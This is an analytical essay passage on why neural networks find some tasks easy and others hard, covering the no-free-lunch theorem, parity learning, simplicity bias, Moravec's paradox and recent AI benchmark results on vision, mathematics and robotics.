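If design matters most, a network with a less brain-like design should find intuitive tasks harder. Vision is a good test because transformers, which engineers designed for language, have much less brain-like structure built in than convolutional networks. In 2020, researchers at Google found that transformers were worse than convolutional networks at classifying images after training on about a million images, but matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions. The brain-like design reduced the number of examples a network needed, but networks could learn the task without it.

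If brains and networks learn in the same way, tasks that offer plenty to predict should be easy for both. Speech fits this well, since it offers something to predict at every moment. But temperature readings from a thousand weather stations also offer plenty to predict, and nobody understands them at a glance. It is also unclear how similar the two ways of learning are. Nobody knows what learning procedure the brain uses, and the amounts of data are very different. Cannell estimated that a brain processes the equivalent of about ten billion tokens in a lifetime of training, while GPT-3 trained on about fifty times as much.

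If the data matter most, networks should be good at any task for which people have left many good examples. That includes intuitive tasks such as conversation, but also deliberate ones such as law, mathematics and programming, because people have written so much of them down. Programmers publish their code, but nobody publishes the nerve signals that move their fingers as they tie a shoelace. Networks that learn from human records should therefore become good at programming before tying shoelaces, although most people find shoelaces far easier. This is close to Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement, and the opposite of what we would expect from the performance claim. The data argument also doesn't cover AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games.

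### What "near" would have to mean

Even if networks are near humans in the space of possible minds, it doesn't follow that they find the same tasks easy. That would follow only if nearby minds always had similar abilities, and none of these arguments shows that they do.

A small difference between minds can remove the sort of ability that the similarity explanation is about. Damage to one part of the brain can cause face blindness, and a person with this condition may fail to recognise a close friend by face while being like everyone else in most of their brain, in how they learn and in what they have experienced. Very different systems can also share an ability, as a pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can both multiply. Sloman later distinguished the space of possible designs from the space of requirements that a design might have to meet, and argued that many different designs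 can succeed, in different ways and with different trade-offs.

A better argument would start from a specific similarity between networks and humans and explain why it matters for a specific task. For example, convolutional networks and the visual cortex both use small detectors, which help them recognise a cat wherever it appears. This explains one shared ability without any claim about the overall distance between networks and people, but it does not extend to conversation or chess.

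The overall distance may not be well defined, because it depends on which traits are compared. People are closer to Yudkowsky's petunia than to any computer in the chemistry of their cells, but closer to a language model in the ability to follow a sentence. There is no agreed map of the space. Ball wrote in 2022 that mapping it had scarcely begun, and the synopsis of a talk for AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, still called for a map that does not put humans first.

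If minds are software, as Yampolskiy assumes, an obvious way to measure the distance between two networks is to count the weights in which they differ, but this gives strange results. The 1,000 units of a layer, each keeping its own connections, can be arranged in 1,000! ways, a number with 2,568 digits. The network gives the same answers in every arrangement, although two arrangements may differ in almost every weight of that layer. A tiny change in the weights can also have a large effect. Suppose a classifier has 25 million weights, of which 2,000 lead to the unit for "cat" and another 2,000 to the unit for "dog". Exchanging those two sets changes less than 0.02% of the weights, but the network then labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats. The measure can't be applied to brains at all, because there is no way to pair a brain's connections with a network's weights.

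Comparing behaviour avoids that problem, since people and networks can attempt the same tasks. Someone could give both a thousand tasks, record how hard each task was for people and for networks, and call them near if the results agreed. But then "networks are near humans" would only mean that they find the same tasks easy, so it could not explain why they do. To explain that, the distance would have to measure something other than ability, such as how each system encodes what it sees. Experiments would then have to show that systems close together on that measure find the same tasks easy.

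## The view that the structure of the world makes tasks easy for any good learner

If images and sentences have a structure that makes them easy for any good learner, networks and people could both find them easy without being similar in other ways. But someone who holds this view has to explain which structure matters, because no learner is good at every possible task.

### No learner is best at everything

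David Wolpert proved a version of this in the 1990s, in what is now called the no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns inputs that a learner has not met in training. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1. A task is one way of labelling all of them, and a learner is any fixed rule that turns some labelled examples into guesses about the rest. If every possible task counts equally, then every learner gets exactly half of the unseen inputs wrong on average:

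E[share of unseen inputs that learner A gets wrong] = 1/2, for every learner A,

where E is the average over all tasks.

The proof pairs each task with a twin that has the same labels on the training examples and the opposite label on every other input. The learner receives the same examples in both cases, so it makes the same guesses. If it gets 90% of the unseen inputs right on one task, it gets 10% right on the twin, and the average for the pair is 50%.

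Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives 8 kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide them into tasty and not tasty. Someone tries six kinds and likes none of them. That leaves four possibilities for the other two kinds. A learner that predicts "neither is tasty" is completely right in one of the four, half right in two and completely wrong in one, and the same is true of a learner that predicts "both are tasty".

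Engineers often choose between learners by hiding some of the labelled examples and picking the learner that predicts them best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that if all tasks count equally, picking the learner that predicts the hidden examples worst does just as well on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that counting all tasks equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since even after six bad bowls, the seventh would still have a 50% chance of being good. Wolpert uses the equal count to show that performance depends on how well a learner is aligned with the tasks it meets, and he doesn't claim that real tasks are all equally likely. If P(f) is the probability of meeting task f, and s(f) is the learner's score on it, the expected score is the sum of P(f) × s(f) over all tasks. This is high only if the learner scores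 well on the tasks that are likely to come up. So a learner needs an inductive bias that suits its tasks. A bias that lets it beat guessing on some tasks must make it do worse than guessing on others.

The structural view therefore has to be that the tasks people care about have enough in common for one sort of bias to suit most of them, not that some learners are good at everything.

There is good evidence that real tasks are at least very unlike random ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Short programs are scarce, so at most about one string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels in collections of photographs and tables of data. For most collections, the compressed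 labels took far less space than a plain list of the labels, even counting the space for the network itself. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

### What real tasks have in common

Networks with a few million weights classify pictures well, even though there are far too many possible pictures for any network to store a separate answer for each one. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) attribute this to physics in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* They argue that the laws of nature produce only a tiny fraction of all conceivable data, and that networks happen to be well suited to much the same fraction.

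Physical quantities interact only a few at a time, and the equations of physics rarely multiply more than four of them together. Interactions are also local, meaning that things directly affect only what is next to them. The laws of physics are symmetric, in that the same laws hold in different places and at different times.

Suppose a microphone takes 1,000 readings of air pressure, and someone wants a formula for the logarithm of each possible recording's probability. If the formula can multiply any two readings together, but no more than two, it has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, it has a few thousand. If the interaction is also the same at every moment, it needs only three.

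The world also tends to produce data in stages. In a deliberately simplified example from Lin and colleagues, a choice between cat and dog leads to a body shape, a colouring and a posture. These determine a two-dimensional image, which is then scaled, moved and placed on a background. Each stage takes few numbers to describe, and a network with several layers can undo the stages one by one.

Adding layers can greatly reduce the number of units a network needs. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers. With more layers, it needs only slightly more than four units per multiplication, so multiplying twenty numbers takes fewer than a hundred units instead of over a million.

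This is a good explanation of why a modest network can represent the solution to many tasks in vision and sound, but only if the data keep these properties. Lin and colleagues warn that when a dataset includes only some of the quantities in a simple physical system, the relationship between them can be very complicated. They say much less about language. They expect drawings, text and music to resemble natural data far more than random data, but they don't derive this from physics.

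### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning in brains and machines at MIT, has a more general account that doesn't rely on physics. He and his colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because useful functions consist of many small parts, each depending on only a few inputs.

Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible functions.

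Now suppose the function is a fixed tree of small parts called gates. Four gates take two inputs each, two more combine those results in pairs, and a last gate combines the remaining two. A gate with two binary inputs has to give an output for each of the four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. The seven gates together allow at most 16⁷ = 2²⁸ functions, about 268 million. The actual number is lower because different choices of gates can produce the same function.

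If a function of 8 inputs is arbitrary, the answers to 255 of the 256 input combinations give a learner no information about the last one. If the function fits the tree, 28 examples could be enough, provided each one rules out half the remaining candidates. The gap widens quickly as inputs are added. With 16 inputs, there are 2^65,536 functions, but at most 2^60 of them fit a tree of fifteen gates.

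In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues (2025) call a function compositionally sparse if it has this sort of structure, with each part depending on no more than some small, fixed number of inputs, and the number of parts growing no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs to the whole function. The parts do not have to be connected in a tree. For functions of real numbers rather than bits, the paper cites a theorem about how many weights a network needs to approximate a function of d inputs to within an error ε. A network with one hidden layer may need about ε^−d weights. If the function is made of two-input parts, a deep network with the same connections between parts needs about d × ε^−2. With 8 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 100 million weights against 800, leaving out constant factors.

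They also prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse, because an efficient program can be turned into a circuit of reasonable size, and a circuit consists of gates with few inputs. The account is therefore very general, but it doesn't explain well why some tasks are easier than others, since both easy and hard tasks can have this structure. Recognising a cat presumably has it, and long multiplication and encryption certainly do.

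### A function that training does not find

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) similarly objects that Lin and colleagues' account leaves out what needs explaining, which is how networks find the functions that work. Parity shows why finding a function is a separate problem from representing it.

Suppose someone secretly picks some of the 8 inputs, and the answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The tree of seven gates can compute this function. Each bottom gate checks whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1 if both were picked, copies the picked input if only one was, and outputs 0 if neither was. Every gate above checks whether exactly one of its inputs is 1. A learner that knows the answer is a parity has only 2⁸ = 256 candidates to consider, one for each possible choice of inputs.

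Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on this task with different numbers of inputs, d. Each network had a hidden layer of 10d units, although 3d/2 units could represent any of these parities. The networks learned the task when d was small, but accuracy fell as d grew. At around 30 inputs, they still did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. Sutskever's attempt, which used the parity of a whole string, failed at about the same length.

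Training fails because it moves each weight against the slope of the loss, and that slope hardly depends on which inputs were chosen. Any two different choices give the same answer on exactly half of all possible combinations of input values, so knowing the answer for one choice doesn't help predict the answer for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at any given setting of the weights, the variance of the slope across the possible choices is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of inputs and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 30 inputs, 2^d is over a billion. Making the network deeper or wider does not solve this.

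The proof that training fails assumes the slopes contain tiny errors. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the usual training procedure could therefore still succeed, because the exact slopes on a list of random examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) suggests that training could succeed from carefully chosen starting weights. The result is therefore strong evidence that ordinary training fails on parity, but it doesn't prove that networks can never learn it.

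Parity is easy for some learners. Each example gives an equation that constrains which inputs can belong to the chosen set. With 30 inputs, about 40 random examples nearly always determine the answer, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly. A program that solves equations is therefore much better at this task than a neural network, but it couldn't recognise cats.

Recognizing a cat is easier for a network than computing parity because a partial solution helps. A pointed ear makes "cat" more likely, so a network that starts to detect ears gets a lower loss, and further training can add whiskers and fur. If the answer is the parity of ten digits, someone who knows nine of them still has only a fifty-fifty chance of being right. Detecting some of the digits does not lower the loss, so training cannot reach the solution by gradual improvement.

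Some functions include parities but can be learned in stages. Danhofer and colleagues discuss staircase functions, which add up the parity of one input, the parity of that input and a second, the parity of those two and a third, and so on. The first input alone predicts part of the answer, so the network can learn it first. Each later parity then adds only one input to a parity the network has already learned.

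Labelling the intermediate results can also help. In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks several small pictures at once, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The task was to determine whether the number of lines sloping down was odd or even. When the researchers labelled the slope of each line as well as the final answer, training took only 2,500 steps. Training on the final answer alone was much slower, and with enough pictures it made no progress in 20,000 steps. Bai and colleagues' network learned multiplication for a similar reason after they added running totals as a training goal.

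Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as modern encryption requires, then no efficient method can learn every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. A function having small parts therefore doesn't guarantee that networks can learn it, so their ability to learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs must also depend on something else about faces.

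A more plausible version of the structural view is that a task is easy to learn by ordinary training if it has small parts that are useful on their own, or if the examples show the intermediate results. Recognition has such parts, but calculating the middle digits of a long product does not, at least for a network that receives only the problems and the answers.

### A bias towards simple functions

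Even when training works, many functions fit the training examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied tasks with seven binary inputs, where each function is a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible combination of inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the outputs until they got them all right, then tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 functions that fit the training examples, about 18 quintillion, and only one of them gets every test output right. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test, but ordinary networks did much better when the target function was simple.

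To find out which functions networks tend to compute before training, Mingard and colleagues gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. They measured each function's complexity, K, by a method related to file compression. For example, if a function copies the first input, its list of outputs is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well. Any particular simple function turned up far more often than any particular complex one, with the probability falling roughly as 2^−K. But there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so the two trends cancel. The network was therefore about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one, even though nearly all functions are complex.

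They then weakened this bias in networks whose units use the tanh function by making the starting weights vary more, which makes complex functions more likely. The altered networks still got all 64 training examples right, but they did much worse on the test when the target was simple. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. In the altered networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the huge number of complex functions.

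The researchers changed the bias and the performance changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between simplicity and success. Some of the bias seems to come from the network's design rather than from training. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that training arrives at a given function about as often as trying random weights until some fit the examples would.

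Goldblum and colleagues found signs of the same bias in settings more realistic than functions of seven bits. They took tables of data, such as records for predicting flight delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel for each column. Convolutional networks still learned to predict the labels well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a bias towards simple functions could account for nearly all of this success.

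Goldblum and colleagues also measured how likely GPT-3 was to continue a sequence of numbers according to various formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from human text, but the researchers found a similar one in untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. These networks were far more likely to produce a repeating pattern like 0, 1, 0, 1 than an irregular one, so at least some of the bias does not come from human text.

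A short description does not make a function easy to find, though. The parity of 30 inputs, for example, takes only one sentence to describe. Mingard and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on how likely a function is, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Networks are biased towards some simple functions, but apparently not towards parity.

### Networks can also fit random labels

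Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks are not restricted to simple functions. They trained several networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 for training, then trained the same designs again with every label replaced by a random one. The results below are from training without the usual measures against memorising. Guessing would get 10% right.

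| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Learning the random labels took only somewhat longer than learning the true ones. The networks could also fit pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

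When a simple function fits the examples, a network tends to find it, but when none does, training can still reach a complex one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training reached only simple functions, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Goldblum and colleagues call this preference for simple functions, which doesn't rule out complex ones, a soft bias. They point out that other kinds of learner can fit random labels as well.

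Zhang and colleagues' result partly supports the structural view. The same Inception network, trained in the same way on the same photographs, got 86% of the test right when the labels followed a pattern and 10% when they didn't. Whatever the network contributed, it didn't help on the test without structure in the task.

A simple function that fits the data can still be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem often depends on a superficial feature of the training examples, and fails when the test examples are different. If every cat in the training pictures is on the left, the rule "something on the left" is simpler than any description of a cat. So a bias towards simplicity helps only when the simple patterns in the training examples also hold outside them.

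### One world for brains and networks

A brain and a network might both be good at recognising cats because each has a bias that suits pictures of the world. The structure of the task would then be the common cause of their shared ability, and that ability would not show that they are alike in any other respect.

Lin and colleagues come close to making this argument. They note that human brains would fail at almost all functions, just as deep networks would, because almost all functions look random. They also note that biological and artificial visual systems both begin with local operations. Engineers took this idea for convolutional networks from the visual cortex, so it was not an independent discovery. Transformers are a better example because they came to match convolutional networks with much less of this structure built in.

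Stronger support comes from tasks that networks do well and people cannot do intuitively. Danhofer and colleagues list protein structure prediction among the successes of deep networks. The task has structure because a protein's shape follows from physical interactions, but nobody can look at a list of amino acids and see the folded molecule. Nor can people tell intuitively from a table of flight records which planes will be late. If networks were good at tasks because they resembled people, their success at these would be hard to explain.

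But the structure of the world does not make a task easy for every learner. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a fully connected network classified 52% of new photographs correctly and the Inception network 86%, though both had fitted the training photographs perfectly. The difference is that a fully connected network lacks the small detectors of a convolutional network such as Inception. Every unit in its first hidden layer receives every pixel, with nothing to mark which pixels are neighbours.

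Researchers disagree somewhat about which part of the convolutional design matters. Lin and colleagues give weight to both locality and symmetry, but Danhofer and colleagues credit the small size of the detectors, not their reuse everywhere in the input. In either case, the network needed a suitable bias as well as a suitable task.

The phrase "any good learner" therefore risks making the claim circular. If a good learner is one whose bias suits the task, every good learner finds the task easy by definition, and the claim explains nothing. The claim is informative only if it means that learners with very different designs end up good at the same tasks. The transformers are evidence for this, because data made up for what their design lacked. The equation solver is evidence against it, because it is excellent at parity but fails on photographs.

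Language is a difficult case for a different reason. Unlike the shape of a cat, languages were made by people, and each generation of children had to be able to learn them, so some of their structure probably comes from the way human brains work. A network that exploits this structure is adapting to a part of the world that humans shaped. For language, then, the structural view and the similarity explanation overlap, which is why experiments on artificial languages that people cannot learn are useful.

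### When a shared bias counts as a resemblance

A defender of the similarity explanation can reply that sharing an inductive bias is a way of being alike. If people and networks both favour local patterns and simple rules, they share a trait that affects what they can learn, which is what the similarity explanation requires. The claim that both got this bias from the same world only explains how they became similar.

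I think this reply is right, but it leaves little of the similarity explanation. By the no-free-lunch theorem, any learner that does well on a set of tasks must have a bias that suits them. A network that recognises cats would therefore resemble a person in this sense, but so would a pigeon or an alien that had learned to recognise cats. Most people who say networks resemble humans mean something more specific, so the useful question is whether networks share biases with people beyond those the tasks require.

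Rearranging the pixels in photographs shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. Suppose someone applies the same random rearrangement to every photograph in a collection. No information is lost, and a fully connected network learns the new pictures as well as the old ones, apart from chance variation, because nothing in its design specifies which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network loses the benefit of its small detectors, and a person sees only noise. People and convolutional networks therefore both depend on locality. But real photographs have local structure, so a learner that relies on it is also well matched to the world, and both explanations predict the result.

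A better test would use tasks where the training examples fit more than one rule. Suppose every training example is either a red circle or a blue square, and the learner then has to classify a blue circle. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the examples equally well. If people and networks made the same choice in many cases like this, the examples could not explain why. Their earlier experience still might, since shape could identify most real objects better than colour does. The experiment should therefore include other learners with the same experience.

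Including learners with very different designs would help test this view. If all of them find a task easy, the structure of the task is probably enough to explain why. Tasks like parity, where some learners succeed and others fail on the same examples, would be more informative. If people and neural networks struggled with the same tasks, while equation solvers and other programs found them easy, people and networks would share a limitation that did not come from the structure of the world. One possible reason is that brains also learn by small improvements and need partial solutions to build on, but nobody knows enough about how brains learn to say.

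Similar internal representations would not settle the matter, because two learners might develop them by adapting to the same world. Shared mistakes could be more informative. A person and a network that both label a clear photograph correctly have to agree, but the right answer cannot explain why they would both give the same wrong one. The picture itself might be misleading, as a dog photographed from an odd angle can look like a cat to anyone. But if an equally accurate learner with a different design labels that picture correctly, the error probably comes from something the person and the network have in common.

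## The view that evolution makes effortless skills the hardest to copy

Hans Moravec thought the age of a human skill affects how hard it is for a machine to copy, even though age doesn't change the structure of the task. The machine has to match the skill as natural selection has refined it. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that saw or moved badly left fewer descendants. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that abstract thought is less than a hundred thousand years old, which left selection little time to improve it.

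On this view, how hard a task feels is a misleading guide to how hard it is to copy. Catching a ball feels easy because the brain does most of the work outside awareness, while long multiplication feels hard because the brain has to use circuits that evolved for other purposes. It is therefore easier to build a machine that matches people at multiplication, which they do badly, than one that matches them at catching balls, which they do very well. Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that choosing a chess robot's moves is easy and physically making them is hard.

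If Moravec was right, machines should reach human level last in the skills people find effortless, which is the opposite of the performance claim.

### What evolution could have tuned

A skill's evolutionary age alone can't explain why it is hard to copy. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil gives this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), an essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. To find out which old skills should be hard to copy, Erdil asked what evolution could have improved.

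He started from the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The list of connection strengths is more than 100,000 times too large to fit in the genome.

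Erdil concluded, much as Cannell had, that genes can specify the brain's layout, its learning procedure and some basic instincts, but that a person must acquire the connection strengths by learning. Evolution is therefore more like the work of engineers who decide how to build and train a network than like the training itself.

The calculation doesn't rule out all inborn connection strengths. A few genes could specify millions of connections that repeat one pattern, just as a short program can print a very long string if the string is regular enough. Foals are probably born with some connections of this kind for walking. But Moravec's conclusion holds either way, because selection can improve both an inborn circuit for walking and a procedure for learning to walk.

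Erdil then compared the brain's resources with those of AI systems. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. A person of about 30 has lived for a billion seconds, so their training amounts to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. By his estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation and learned from far more data. If the brain's learning procedure were no better than theirs, they should already have been superhuman. Since they weren't, he inferred that the brain has better procedures for some tasks. It clearly doesn't for others, since many language models could already read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them.

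Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Age matters because selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is a matter of life and death for bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

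This argument assumes that evolution still had better designs to find. If it had found the best possible way to see within a million years, further selection would not have improved vision. Erdil takes the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as a sign that long selection did produce better designs, but he accepts that this is not decisive.

Erdil also believes that brains and artificial networks work on fundamentally similar principles. He still expects networks to match humans' effortless skills last, because natural selection tuned the brain for some jobs and hardly at all for others. So one can accept the resemblance that the similarity explanation relies on and still reject the performance claim.

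### Why a well-tuned skill looks easy

Erdil thinks people misjudge difficulty because they judge a skill by how much the best performers stand out, and heavy selection leaves little room to stand out. He writes that nobody inherits a metabolism ten times more efficient than other people's, but one person could easily be ten times more productive at mathematical research than another for genetic reasons. Almost everyone controls their muscles well and very few people play chess well, so chess seems harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, which Erdil thinks is the exact opposite of the true order.

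This gives him a rough forecasting rule. The larger the gap in skill between the median person and the best people after the same amount of training, the sooner machines should take over the task.

The rule is hard to apply to the skills it matters for most, such as walking, because all healthy adults have had far more than fifty hours' practice at them. A small gap can also result from an easy test. Nearly everyone can name the cat in a clear photograph, so people's scores on that test barely differ, but some people are far better than others at recognising a stranger's face. Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many.

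### The predictions of 2024

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, along with software engineering, parts of senior management, and the kinds of art that don't need manual skill. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, because their work depends on perception and dexterity.

Mathematics has gone much as he expected. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-unsolved problem in graph theory. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's next flagship model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems written to be difficult even for specialists.

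The same has happened in software. According to Kimi (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its Kimi K3 model, an early version of K3 did most of its own developers' work on speeding up programs for graphics processors. The announcement also reports that K3 spent about two hours on an astrophysics project that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Companies choose which successes to announce, but these examples show at least partial automation, and Erdil predicted only that automation would be partial or full.

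Predictions about art and management are harder to score. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) found in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* that GPT-6 Astra beat earlier reference models at generating and editing images, but a benchmark score doesn't show that people would value the images as art. For management, Erdil mainly predicted that AI would make managers more productive, which is true of almost any useful tool.

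The prediction about manual work has held so far. A factory robot can repeat one movement on identical parts in identical positions. In an unfamiliar home, cups differ and drawers stick, and a robot has to notice when something is slipping and correct its grip at once. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, though they did not always succeed. Quanta Magazine's *Neural networks* page lists a March 2026 article on why humanoid robots still struggle with small tasks after a decade of vast improvement.

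Robots are unreliable even at getting around. Rasheed and colleagues tested six leading general-purpose systems on robot navigation, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 78% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, a robot with that success rate would complete an errand of five equally difficult trips 29% of the time, even if it didn't have to pick anything up.

None of this shows that evolution is the reason. Companies have far fewer recordings of robot movements than pages of text, so if the amount of training data determines which skills are automated first, robots should also come late. Erdil's 2024 essay also considered data, and expected early automation where a system can train on much more data than a person meets in a lifetime. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) adds the cost of getting reward signals to the factors a forecaster should consider. His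 reasons all support the same prediction for programming, since the skill is recent and programmers have published enormous amounts of code, so his success there doesn't show which reason was right.

### Whether reasoning can do without the older skills

Moravec thought of reasoning as a late addition to an old brain. You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox* quotes him calling it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only with the support of much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of sensing and moving. That dependence is awkward for his explanation. Someone planning how to get a sofa through a doorway reasons in steps, but each step depends on picturing how the sofa would turn. If most reasoning is like that, a machine can't reason without the older skills, and there is no reason to expect machines to master reasoning first.

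*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the vision of early childhood as a foundation for language and abstract reasoning, but its results count against a strict version of that claim. It reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, while the model's preview version got only 49.7% of the paper's elementary visual tasks right. Part of the gap may exist because MMMU does not always require sight. The paper cites a finding that models could score 42.9% on it without the pictures. Even so, a network can evidently answer many college-level questions while doing worse than a child on elementary visual tasks.

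A defender of the objection can reply that language models got the foundation secondhand. The people who wrote their training text had learned a good deal by seeing and handling things, and they wrote much of it down, such as that a glass dropped on stone will break. I find this explanation of how the models manage plausible. But the defender then concedes that, in practice, a machine can reason about glasses without being able to pick one up.

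The dependence is easier to see when the reasoning has to start from a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave on visual tasks meant to call on intuition, such as judging what fits where or what is within reach. Errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction something was facing, accounted for 53% of the failures. Another 41% came from failing to infer what the picture only implied, and just 5% came from abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the weakness isn't specific to one company's design.

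### Visual tests that children can take

In one BabyVision question, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person follows each line by eye. The Gemini model described each route in words, lost track of the lines where they crossed, and swapped the bins for the cup and the apple core.

Chen and colleagues collected 388 such questions, which involve tracing lines, spotting small differences, picturing solid shapes and continuing patterns. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 ranked second among the models, behind Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 34.4%. The adults made no mistakes when counting the blocks in a three-dimensional pile, while no model scored above 20.5% on that task.

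They also gave 20 of the questions to children from one school, twenty each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. To score below Gemini, the three-year-olds must have missed at least about a fifth of the questions, so Chen and colleagues exaggerate when they write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly.

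Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. A phrase such as "curves left, then right" fits many curves, so the description loses the exact outline. Consistent with this, the models did better on patterns whose rule is easy to put into words, such as rotation, on which the best model reached 70%. The explanation rests largely on the reasoning that models wrote out before giving wrong answers, so it is a reasonable but unproven hypothesis.

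By July the gap in reported scores had almost closed. In Kimi's results table, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.9%. These models could write and run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel, so the scores are not directly comparable with January's. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles, Kimi K3 scored 23% without Python and 41% with it.

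A model that writes a program to follow a line turns an intuitive task into a deliberate one. It gets close to the adult score, but it needs far more computation than a single pass through a network, so the task still isn't easy for it if easy means needing little computation.

### Games that people learn without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that people had solved all 135 games without preparation, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

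That figure depends on how many actions the model took, so it is not the share of games the model could solve. The score for a completed level is (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1, where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that finished every level but took three times as many actions as that person would score only 11%.

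Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

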